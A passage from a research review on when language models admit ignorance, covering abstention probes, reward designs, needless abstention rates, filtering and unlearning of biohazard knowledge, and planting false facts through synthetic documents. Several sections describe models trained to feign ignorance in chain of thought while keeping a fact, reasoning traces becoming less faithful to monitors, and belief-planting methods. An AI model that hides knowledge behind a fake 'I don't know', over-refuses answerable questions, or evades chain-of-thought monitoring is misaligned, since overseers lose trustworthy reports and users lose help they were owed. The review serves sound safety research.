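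Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default, whereas the early layers of these smaller models favoured answering. The findings may be compatible because the studies used different methods, but differences in training may also have given the models different defaults.

### A small network that makes the decision

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether a model should answer. Its inputs are the separate contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components, instead of only their total. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original margin, counting a decision as correct if it is to answer an answerable question or abstain on an unanswerable one.

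| Benchmark | Why some questions have no answer | Margin alone | Added network |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 70.7% | 92.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The supplied passage does not contain it | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | A necessary document is missing | 70.4% | 77.4% |
| Average | | 69.2% | 81.4% |

The network improved decisions by 12.2 percentage points and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two benchmarks not used in training, the average gain was 6.9 points. A network of the same size that read randomly chosen components averaged 69.4% accuracy, no better than the margin. HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's full internal state, reached 79.2%, so some useful information lies outside the circuit.

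### Unanswerable questions and unlearned facts

If these results carry over to missing facts, a model that invents an answer often has some internal sign that it should abstain, and part of the problem is that this sign has too little effect on the reply. But none of the benchmarks includes questions whose answer is a real fact that was absent from training. Two leave information out of a text the model can read, and KUQ uses questions that nobody can settle. The multiple sclerosis question comes from KUQ. Any answer to it counts as unsupported because the matter is an open research problem, although many readers would find a cautious "yes" reasonable.

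Another problem with KUQ is that its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in style. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that a simple classifier could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 using only the words in each question. Since the added network made its largest gain on KUQ, some of that gain may come from recognising a type of question.

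Kamiński and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question works on another. Probes transferred well between two sets of maths problems with missing information (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97). Probes trained on SelfAware, a set of questions with no known answer, scored close to chance on one of those maths sets (0.46 to 0.57). Removing the influence of wording narrowed this gap in some models, so they leave open whether models represent the two kinds separately. Either way, a probe that detects an unsolved problem may not detect that the model never learned someone's birthday.

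In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was active on text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". On questions about films, cities and songs, the feature was also more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73.

Telling a model to abstain may be more practical than using an internal signal, even a useful one. Kamiński and colleagues made four models abstain whenever a probe judged a question unanswerable, which raised the share of questions handled correctly from 32–43% to 52–61%. A one-line prompt telling the models to abstain when necessary raised it to 58–66%. In two of the models, the probe's threshold transferred badly, so the probe flagged almost every maths problem and none of the questions about passages.

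### Signals inside a chain of thought

Nguyen and colleagues measure the margin before the model writes its first token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between that point and its answer, so its decision has many chances to change. Even in the short replies they studied, most mismatches between the margin and the model's behaviour occurred when the model began to answer and then reversed.

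*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* trained probes on the internal states of five open reasoning models as they worked through 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable maths problems. The probes became steadily better at telling the two kinds apart as the reasoning progressed, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end.

Kamiński and colleagues got a similar result for one of these models from the prompt alone, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.95 on two sets of maths problems. So on problems of this kind, a sign that something is missing exists before the model starts reasoning. It can persist throughout the reasoning, sometimes alongside written doubts, without the model abstaining.

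When the chains of thought were interrupted in the earlier study, models that eventually failed to abstain answered "I don't know" less often, and with lower confidence, than models that eventually abstained. This resembles the weak late correction in Nguyen and colleagues' models, although the two studies used different methods.

The researchers then used a probe to monitor the reasoning and, without retraining the model, intervened to encourage abstention when the probe detected an unanswerable problem. On one set of problems, correct abstentions rose from 17% to 61% in an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 54% to 78% in Qwen3-14B. Both models' accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one to two percentage points.

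The signal may be weaker when the model never learned the fact. If a reasoning model recognises the subject, as Haiku did with Karpathy, its chain of thought may add related facts that strengthen the impression that it knows the answer. Neither study of maths problems tested this.

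## Can a reasoning model be trained to admit that it lacks a fact?

A probe can detect signs of a missing fact inside a model, but a chatbot's user needs the model itself to act on them. The usual target is calibrated abstention, in which a model answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstains otherwise. A model can fail by answering without support or by saying "I don't know" when it knows the answer. Ravikumar would leave safety refusals to safety benchmarks, because counting them together with this kind of abstention would distort measures of ability.

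### Rewards that separate errors from abstentions

The simplest method gives the training reward three values instead of two. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the net score applied to one answer at a time, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

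They trained with GRPO, so an abstention becomes more likely when its group has more wrong answers than right ones, which makes the group's average reward negative. If a model abstains four times, answers wrongly three times and answers correctly once, the average is −0.25 and abstention becomes more likely. If it instead answers correctly three times and wrongly once, abstention becomes less likely.

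The researchers trained two ordinary chat models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average results when the models answered from memory, without documents. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two figures. In the right-or-wrong version, an abstention was penalized as much as an error. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to imitate example answers. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the answer to imitate.

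| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% / 53.1% / 14.8% | 22.7% / 61.4% / 15.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% / 63.3% / 0% | 28.6% / 70.6% / 0.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% / 33.5% / 46.6% | 9.8% / 11.3% / 78.9% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% / 20.5% / 48.5% | 18.6% / 12.9% / 68.5% |

The three-way reward removed about three-fifths of Llama's wrong answers and lowered its rate of correct answers by only one percentage point. Qwen's rate of correct answers fell by four points, a loss of nearly a fifth of its correct answers. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention.

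Developers can change the reward for abstaining to adjust how likely an answer must be to be right before the model does better by giving it. A reward of +0.5 raises this break-even point to 75%, and −0.5 lowers it to 25%. When Llama had documents to consult on CRAG, it abstained on 15.4% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with zero and 33.7% with +0.5. Its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8% across the same three settings.

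### Rewarding abstention only when the answer is out of reach

A model may answer wrongly because it made a reasoning mistake, which another attempt could fix, or because it lacks the needed knowledge, which another attempt could not fix. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two causes during training. The model writes a chain of thought that ends in a draft answer, then a short reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and finally an answer or "I don't know". It earns a point if its reflection is right about the draft and loses one if it is wrong.

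The abstention reward is based on 16 attempts at each question. If any final answer is right, the question is treated as one the model can answer, so right answers earn +1 and abstentions earn -1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1. Wrong answers earn 0 in both cases. A separate reward for correctness is weighted more heavily.

REIN counts a question as within reach if the model gets it right at least once in 16 attempts, which is a much lower threshold for answering than the three-way reward sets. A question that the model gets right only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of meeting it. REIN therefore encourages a model to attempt many questions that it will usually get wrong. This makes sense in maths training, where a model can learn to avoid its slips, but the threshold is too low for someone who sees only one answer.

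Huang and colleagues trained models on school maths problems and tested them on two maths and two commonsense benchmarks. They report that REIN cut a "hallucination proxy" by 58–72% compared with the base models, which had only been pretrained, while the trained models still answered 86–91% of questions on average. The proxy is the share of wrong drafts that the model endorses when it reflects on them, not the share of wrong answers a user would receive. In Qwen2.5-7B, the proxy fell by 72%, but wrong final answers fell by 46%, from about 35% of questions to 19%. The chat version of the same model, which is a fairer baseline, answered about 29% wrongly.

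The proxy also favours REIN over rival methods, because the researchers prompted every model to write reflections but most of the rival models had not been trained to. An experiment that added the rewards one at a time gives clearer evidence. On school maths, the abstention reward alone raised accuracy on attempted questions from 84.8% to 90.2%, and the reflection reward added only 0.4 points.

To check whether the abstentions were justified, the researchers sampled 64 answers per question and counted a question as out of reach if all 64 were wrong. Between 78% and 83% of the model's abstentions were on out-of-reach questions, but the model still answered 27–34% of all such questions.

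### Naming what is missing

A bare "I don't know" gives a user little to act on. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for explaining why it can't answer. One of its problems defines x and asks for x² + y without defining y, so a good reply abstains and points out that y is undefined. On unanswerable questions, abstaining earns 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if a small checking model judges that the explanation matches a reference. On answerable questions, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and "I don't know" loses a point.

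They applied this reward to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on example answers. The reinforcement learning used the problems from *The Hallucination Tax*, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table compares versions of the model on the researchers' own test.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: also names what is missing |
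|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Liang and colleagues say that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, and it does compared with the original model. But the same model scored ten points higher on the answerable questions when it was trained without unanswerable ones. Five examples in the prompt also produced most of the gain in abstention without any training.

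### Stopping when the gap is noticed

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) worked with models already trained to reason. On unanswerable questions, these models detected that information was missing within about the first quarter of the chain of thought, but continued reasoning. In a separate experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and they judged when to abstain more accurately than the models did.

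The researchers' reward, called SURE, discourages the extra reasoning:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the chain of thought, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Another language model finds that sentence. If a model first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences in total, its reward is 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12, its reward is 0.917. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in the experiments k stayed about the same or fell.

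SURE raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 percentage points across four reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, according to the results section (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points, and chains of thought became 44% shorter.

The mix of questions in the training data is a likelier main cause of the improvement in abstention than shorter reasoning. About 60% of the questions were unanswerable in all the training runs, and a reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, although it shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions only from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens. A simple length penalty cut the reasoning to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by nine points, so the advantage of SURE is that it saves computation with a smaller loss of accuracy.

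### Prompts, stated confidence and checks afterwards

Telling a model that it may say "I don't know" requires no training, but it removes right answers along with wrong ones. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the chat version of Qwen that Huang and colleagues tested answered 49.8% correctly and 50.2% wrongly. With permission to abstain, it answered 38.7% correctly and 32.8% wrongly. After REIN training, it answered 50.9% correctly and 32.6% wrongly. The training therefore made the model better at choosing which questions to decline.

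Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is and withhold the answer if its confidence is below a threshold. This works only if stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, tested this approach on nine sets of questions. They counted a decision as correct if the model answered when it would have been right or abstained when it would have been wrong. Stated confidence led to the correct decision 56.3% of the time in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and 58.7% in gpt-oss-120b, both reasoning models. Using the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words instead raised these figures to 60.3% and 60.6%.

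These results are weak. Stated confidence did especially poorly on a set that mixed solvable and unsolvable maths problems, where gpt-oss made the correct decision only 50.1% of the time. It reached 80.4% on school maths in which every problem had an answer. However, this measure does not isolate calibration, because a model that never abstains scores its ordinary accuracy. It shows how useful stated confidence is for deciding when to abstain, not how often a model that claims 90% confidence is right.

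Gourabathina and colleagues propose Trace Inversion, which checks a model's reasoning after the model has answered. A language model reads only the chain of thought and reconstructs the question that the reasoning seems to answer. The method then compares this question with the user's in three automatic ways, takes a vote of the results, and abstains if the vote indicates a mismatch. If a user leaves out a condition and the model invents one, the reconstructed question will probably include the invented condition.

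Trace Inversion beat all five rival methods in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. It made the correct decision 73.3% of the time for the DeepSeek model and 76.2% for gpt-oss. But a misread question and a missing fact are different problems. If a model invents a birthday for Adam Kalai, its chain of thought is still about his birthday, so the reconstructed question should match the original. Trace Inversion also did best on a general knowledge test, so it may detect more than misreadings, but those questions were multiple-choice, and the answer options gave the model extra information.

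### What extra abstentions cost

Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain on questions it could answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues gave school maths problems to models they had trained on factual questions. The model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of them and answered 2.4% correctly, whereas the untrained model had answered 83.0% correctly. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on only 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly. R-Tuning uses fixed labels to train a model to decline particular questions, while the three-way reward still rewards correct answers, which encourages the model to keep answering the questions it can.

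Extra caution in REIN also reduced the number of correct answers. When Huang and colleagues trained the model to reflect three times instead of once, it endorsed fewer wrong drafts, but the share of school maths problems it answered correctly fell from 85.0% to 77.9%.

Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how much users mind getting no answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues allow for this by giving abstention its own weight in their score. On CRAG with documents, Llama trained with the three-way reward answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With the right-or-wrong reward, it answered 60.3% correctly and 39.5% wrongly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, the model that almost always answers is better for users only if each abstention loses more than about 0.7 points. Someone looking for film recommendations might mind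 abstentions that much, but someone checking a drug dose probably would not. The weights the researchers tried, from −0.5 to 0.5, are assumptions, not measurements of user preferences.

### From unanswerable questions to unlearned facts

Most of these methods teach a model to recognise a faulty question, but a question about a real person's birthday can be sound even if the model never learned the date. The table shows how three of the rewards apply to that case, assuming that the model guesses at random among 365 dates and, for REIN, that its other 15 attempts are also guesses.

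| Reward | Average for guessing | Average for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1 | 0.003 | −1 |
| TruthRL, three-way | −0.99 | 0 |
| REIN, abstention reward only | 0.003 | 0.92 |

The Abstain-R1 reward would push a model towards inventing a birthday it doesn't know, because the question has an answer and the reward scores "I don't know" below a wrong date. This penalty works well to prevent needless abstention, but it is the same whether the model knows the fact or never learned it. The other two rewards favour admitting ignorance because they depend on whether the model can answer, not on whether an answer exists.

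Tests on other kinds of questions also suggest limited transfer. Abstain-R1's abstention rate rose by 58.7 points on the researchers' own test, which draws on the same sources as some of the training data, but by only 10.1 points on Abstain-QA, which it was not trained on. On SelfAware, which asks questions with no known answer, the rate rose by 9.1 points, although the original model already abstained on 82.3% of them. REIN transferred better from maths to commonsense questions, but those questions rarely depend on an obscure fact.

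TruthRL is the most relevant evidence because it trained and tested models on factual questions. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, its Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.5% of the time. The model had documents to consult in that test, so it may have learned to notice that the documents lacked the answer. Neither trained model was a reasoning model, and TruthRL did not use facts known to be absent from the training data. A failure in all 256 samples shows that the model can't produce a fact, but it doesn't show why.

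### What laboratories report about their own models

Developers reveal much less about how they train models to abstain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to "recognize their mistakes", but doesn't specify any reward for abstaining. The card's overview lists seven points as the most important for safety, including cyberattacks, jailbreaks and misaligned behaviour, but none concerns factual errors or admitting ignorance.

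The card reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. This result concerns safety refusals and does not show that Astra expresses less doubt about facts. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. If this control makes the chain of thought a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, methods that inspect it, such as SURE and Trace Inversion, could become less reliable.

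Anthropic describes honesty as a training goal. Reducing hallucinations was a core objective for Claude Mythos Preview, and the company's definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. The summary says that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. PCWorld's *Claude Opus 4.8 is learning to say AI’s three hardest words* (2026) reports a similar claim by Anthropic about Opus 4.8. Both are second-hand accounts of Anthropic's assessment of its own models.

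In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 was still far more likely than Google's Gemini 4 Argon to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. Argon's score shows that a leading reasoning model can hold back most of its wrong answers, but not whether Google achieved this by rewarding abstention, filtering out low-confidence answers or doing something else.

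## What do models answer when hazardous knowledge was left out of their training?

The experiments on abstention training did not use facts known to be absent from a model's training data, partly because outsiders can rarely tell what that data lacks. Filtering pretraining data avoids this problem because the people who run the filter know what they removed.

### How a filter makes the gap

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* first checks every training document against a list of technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues made the list by having a language model go through 15,231 scientific papers that experts had linked to biological threats and pick out terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They kept 6,178 terms, each with at least 40% of its occurrences in the threat-related papers. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks.

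The strong filter discarded all the others. The weak filter did the same for most of the training text. In the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more science, a small classifier checked each flagged document and kept those that only shared vocabulary with hazardous texts. This cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. In a test on scientific papers and web pages, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

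The researchers trained models with and without filtering and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions. The questions cover what the researchers call proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. The multiple-choice form shows the model all four options, and the model picks one. The fill-in form shows only the question, and the researchers count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on either form. MMLU, in the last column, is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

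| Model | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, fill-in | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored at about chance on the fill-in questions and lost less than two points on general knowledge. Their multiple-choice scores stayed above chance, perhaps because the options contain clues.

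The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter removed practice questions along with the biology. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models could use information in the prompt by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of threat-related papers. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The researchers suggest that a developer could therefore keep sensitive documents in a database that only trusted users' models can search.

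### What the scores count

A fill-in score of 24% shows that a model doesn't favour the right answer over the wrong ones, but not what the model would have written. Neither form of the test allows the model to abstain, and in the fill-in form it doesn't write anything. These were also base models, so nobody had trained them to say "I don't know".

A rough calculation shows how much this leaves out. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options. If its score is s, the share of answers it knows is

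(s − 0.25) / 0.75

By this measure, the unfiltered model knew about 24% of the multiple-choice answers and the filtered models knew 12–14%. Clues in the options probably inflate all three figures. Even the unfiltered model therefore lacked at least three-quarters of the facts, and the scores don't measure how the models handle questions they can't answer.

Other studies use measures that are less direct than the model's answers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia in a way that concentrated its biology knowledge in one part of the model, and then removed that knowledge. It then measured the model's loss, which is how improbable the model finds the actual next word of a text. High loss on biology articles doesn't show whether the model would admit ignorance, write nonsense or confidently name the wrong enzyme.

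Few published studies examine filtered models' free-form answers. Two filtered models could get about the same share of questions right but differ greatly in how often they make up answers to the rest, as o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini do on SimpleQA.

### A familiar subject without its details

Because there is so little direct evidence, any account of how a filtered reasoning model answers is partly inference. O'Brien and colleagues' filter kept any page that contained only one of its listed terms, and the list left out terms common in general biology. The training data can therefore still include news reports, histories and encyclopedia entries that mention a dangerous subject in passing. A model trained on this data would probably recognise the subject's name and know the general science around it, but lack the specific details.

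Models tend to guess under these conditions, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did about Andrej Karpathy's papers and Fan and colleagues' models did about obscure real works. A reasoning model that knows the general science can also go wrong by estimating a missing value from related cases, as in the mixed oxide example, and presenting the estimate as a published figure. Users who ask for a detail usually assume it exists, and Jung and Gonen's reasoning models invented far more in reply to questions that made this kind of assumption.

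This inference may not hold. The 100 blocked terms that O'Brien and colleagues published as a sample include some as general as "bioinformatics", so the filter may have removed much of the surrounding science too. If the filter leaves a model unfamiliar with even the names in a subject, the model may respond as it would to a fictitious subject and abstain more. Safety training also hides the effect, because when a chat model refuses every question on the subject, researchers can't tell whether it would have guessed.

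### What models write about medicine they never learned

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) examined written answers. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens because models can learn from short passages inside unrelated documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A document filter must either discard the whole page or keep the passage. They trained a classifier to mark medical tokens and treated these in one of two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the marked tokens but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

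Removal was much more effective than document filtering. A model trained on unfiltered data needed about 1/7,000 as much computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with removal, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Rathi and Radford then gave the largest models chat training and asked them health questions that people often type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text, or up to 20 according to a chart caption. It reduced relevance and coherence by a factor of three or four. Document filtering had smaller effects.

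Some of the bad answers were circular, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Others were "mostly coherent yet totally false", such as one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. None of the three answers quoted in the paper's main text includes an admission of ignorance. An appendix has more examples, but the researchers scored the answers only for relevance, coherence and correctness, so the scores don't show how often the models abstained. The errors are also crude, and a larger model with good general knowledge of biology might make up something much more plausible.

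Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtered models can learn to refuse. They trained the chat models to decline health questions in one sentence while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. Models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Models trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

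The researchers think this is because a model trained with removal only has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. As evidence, they found that probes on the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered one, but did badly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model can therefore learn to decline a whole field, but probably can't learn to decline some medical questions and answer others.

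This result partly fits the inference about familiar names, since removing the medical words makes the whole field unfamiliar to the model. But familiarity can't be the full explanation, because the subject was most familiar to the unfiltered model, which still learned to refuse more selectively than the document-filtered one. The refusals also depended on the subject of the question, so they are closer to safety refusals than to abstentions. They show that filtering need not stop a developer from controlling how a model responds, but not that a filtered model can recognise which facts it lacks.

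### A filtered reasoning model

The clearest public case of a reasoning model with a deliberate gap in its knowledge is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 in versions with about 117 and 21 billion parameters. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, then trained the models to reason with methods similar to those for o3. The card gives these hallucination rates, which OpenAI calculates as shares of all questions.

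| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| PersonQA | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

These high rates don't show that filtering makes a model guess, because neither test covers the filtered subject. OpenAI points to model size as an explanation, since smaller models know less, and the smaller gpt-oss model did worse on both tests. GPT-4o had the same filters and still abstained on 69% of the unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*. The PersonQA figures also vary between publications. OpenAI's April 2025 system card gave o4-mini a rate of 48%, 12 points higher than in this table.

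The figures do show a strong tendency to answer rather than abstain. A model that gives wrong answers to 91% of difficult general questions is unlikely to become cautious about biology it wasn't taught, unless safety training makes it refuse. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, longer thinking made gpt-oss-20b guess more on SimpleQA. Longer thinking might also increase guessing about filtered facts, but these figures can't show whether it does.

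Outsiders can't easily test this by asking about facts known to be missing, because the card's section on pretraining data describes the filter in a single sentence. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what it removed or how they had checked that it worked. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to use a web browsing tool, which could supply a missing fact much as the abstracts did in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

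### Garbled answers after unlearning

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it, and the results are often quite different. One simple method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model assigns that text lower and lower probability. In examples from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model treated this way answered questions by repeating the word "always" endlessly, even when asked about real authors and world facts that it was supposed to remember. A test that counted only right answers on the unwanted subject would record this collapse as successful forgetting.

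*BLADE* (2026) describes a more selective method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject. The model's replies on other subjects stayed coherent, but on the unwanted one it sometimes produced strings of symbols that were not language. The researchers argue that this is better than a plausible wrong answer about hazardous or private matters, which may mislead users, because obvious nonsense shows that the knowledge is absent. They say a developer could easily convert such output into a standard "I don't know". However, this would work only on visibly garbled replies, which the model produces only some of the time.

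Studies of filtered models would be clearer if they counted the different kinds of reply separately. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to flag gibberish, with instructions not to confuse gibberish with refusals or coherent wrong answers. A partly correct reply still counts as gibberish if incoherent fragments interrupt it. These studies could use the same kind of judge.

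Some methods applied after pretraining also limit a model's use of information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, to their filtered models. These models were less able to answer questions correctly when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer, whereas models with filtering alone could use it.

When a reasoning model is trained to forget a fact, the fact may still appear in its chain of thought even if the final answer leaves it out. *R-TOFU* (2025) therefore has a language model rate how much of the fact each chain of thought retains or hints at. The study also used GPT-4o to write hesitant chains of thought that reach no answer, with instructions to make them look like earnest reasoning by a model that had realised it lacked the knowledge. A model trained on such examples could convincingly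 claim ignorance while the fact remained in its weights, so a chain of thought that ends in "I don't know" is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

### Filling the gap with falsehoods

A developer could also deliberately fill the gap with false information. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that this might make a model even harder to misuse than removing true information alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce two corrupted versions of their collection of threat-related papers. In the weak version, the model replaced key numbers, technical terms and names with wrong ones that would look plausible to a non-expert, and left common knowledge alone. In the strong version, it changed the text radically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of training of filtered models.

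The false documents gave no clear advantage over filtering alone, and the models' scores on real proxy knowledge rose in many of the tests. This surprised the researchers, since false text should not teach true facts. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the test questions. They also suspect that the falsehoods were too inconsistent for the models to learn, because Claude had rewritten each paper separately. For example, the same protein might have had a different false name in every document.

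The tests were also poorly suited to detecting whether the false documents worked. The filtered models already scored about 25% on the fill-in questions, so the documents could hardly lower that score. The tests counted only right answers, so they could not show whether the models had begun to confidently state the planted falsehoods.

In a related attempt, the researchers trained small chat models from another group on harmful requests paired with answers that Claude had rewritten to be cooperative but incompetent. This also did little to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

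Planting false facts can work when the documents agree with one another. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers generate many documents that treat the same false claim as true, then train a model on them. Anthropic's alignment team had already published a successful demonstration when O'Brien and colleagues ran their experiment. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested how well the method works when the documents carry an open warning. Some documents began by stating that they were synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. Others said they came from "Makebelievistan" or listed which parts were untrue. Training on them still changed the models' beliefs, and the warnings reduced the effect only for the most outlandish claims.

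This suggests that false technical details would be easy to plant. A wrong temperature or quantity usually looks as plausible as the right one, so a model's other knowledge gives it little reason to reject the false value. This too is an inference, because the plausible claims in the study were not hazardous details from a filtered subject.

Another obstacle is that the usual method needs a separate training run for each fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a single run on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. The aim was for the model to treat any fact in such a tag as if it had learned it in pretraining. The resulting beliefs came close to those from separate runs on some tests but fell short on others. They became more common as the number of training facts grew. The researchers had other uses in mind,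 such as building models with known flaws for safety research.

A model that gives a planted false answer is repeating something it learned, not confabulating. Asking the same question repeatedly can expose a guess, but a planted answer should be the same each time. Internal signals that a subject is unfamiliar would probably not help either, because training has made the falsehood familiar. Whether planting falsehoods is a good defence depends on what people do with the answers they receive.

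## Do made-up hazardous details mislead people who intend harm?

A false answer about a hazardous subject protects others only if the person who receives it believes it and acts on it. That person can't tell whether the model is confabulating or repeating a planted falsehood, because both sound equally confident. Some researchers argue that false answers could stop people who intend harm better than refusals do. This is plausible but depends on how often people trust false answers and how often they catch them, which nobody has measured for people trying to do harm.

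### Why false details might protect others

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who recorded oral histories of cold-war bioweapons programmes, argues in The Economist's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that users who need a model's help won't know when it is giving them bad advice. The magazine calls this the paradox of uplift. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with other resources such as internet search.

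Someone who acts on a wrong detail may also buy the wrong materials, spend weeks on an experiment that can't work and lose confidence. When the experiment fails, a novice will struggle to tell whether the cause was the model's advice, a contaminated sample or poor technique. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argue that bioweapons work takes long trial and error because living organisms behave unpredictably, and that the skill to handle them is a greater barrier than obtaining the materials. A false detail would add another cause of failure to that work.

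A person who gets an abstention loses almost nothing and knows to look elsewhere. A safety refusal may also suggest that the model has an answer worth looking for. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of novices using chatbots, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals are easy to recognise and may push determined users towards other routes. They suggest that misleading replies can raise a user's confidence while diverting effort into dead ends.

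Invented details would also weaken one of the main reasons to worry about chatbots. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a sufficiently advanced model could guide people to what is reliable. A model that makes up details about a hazardous subject can't provide that guidance.

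### Why they might not

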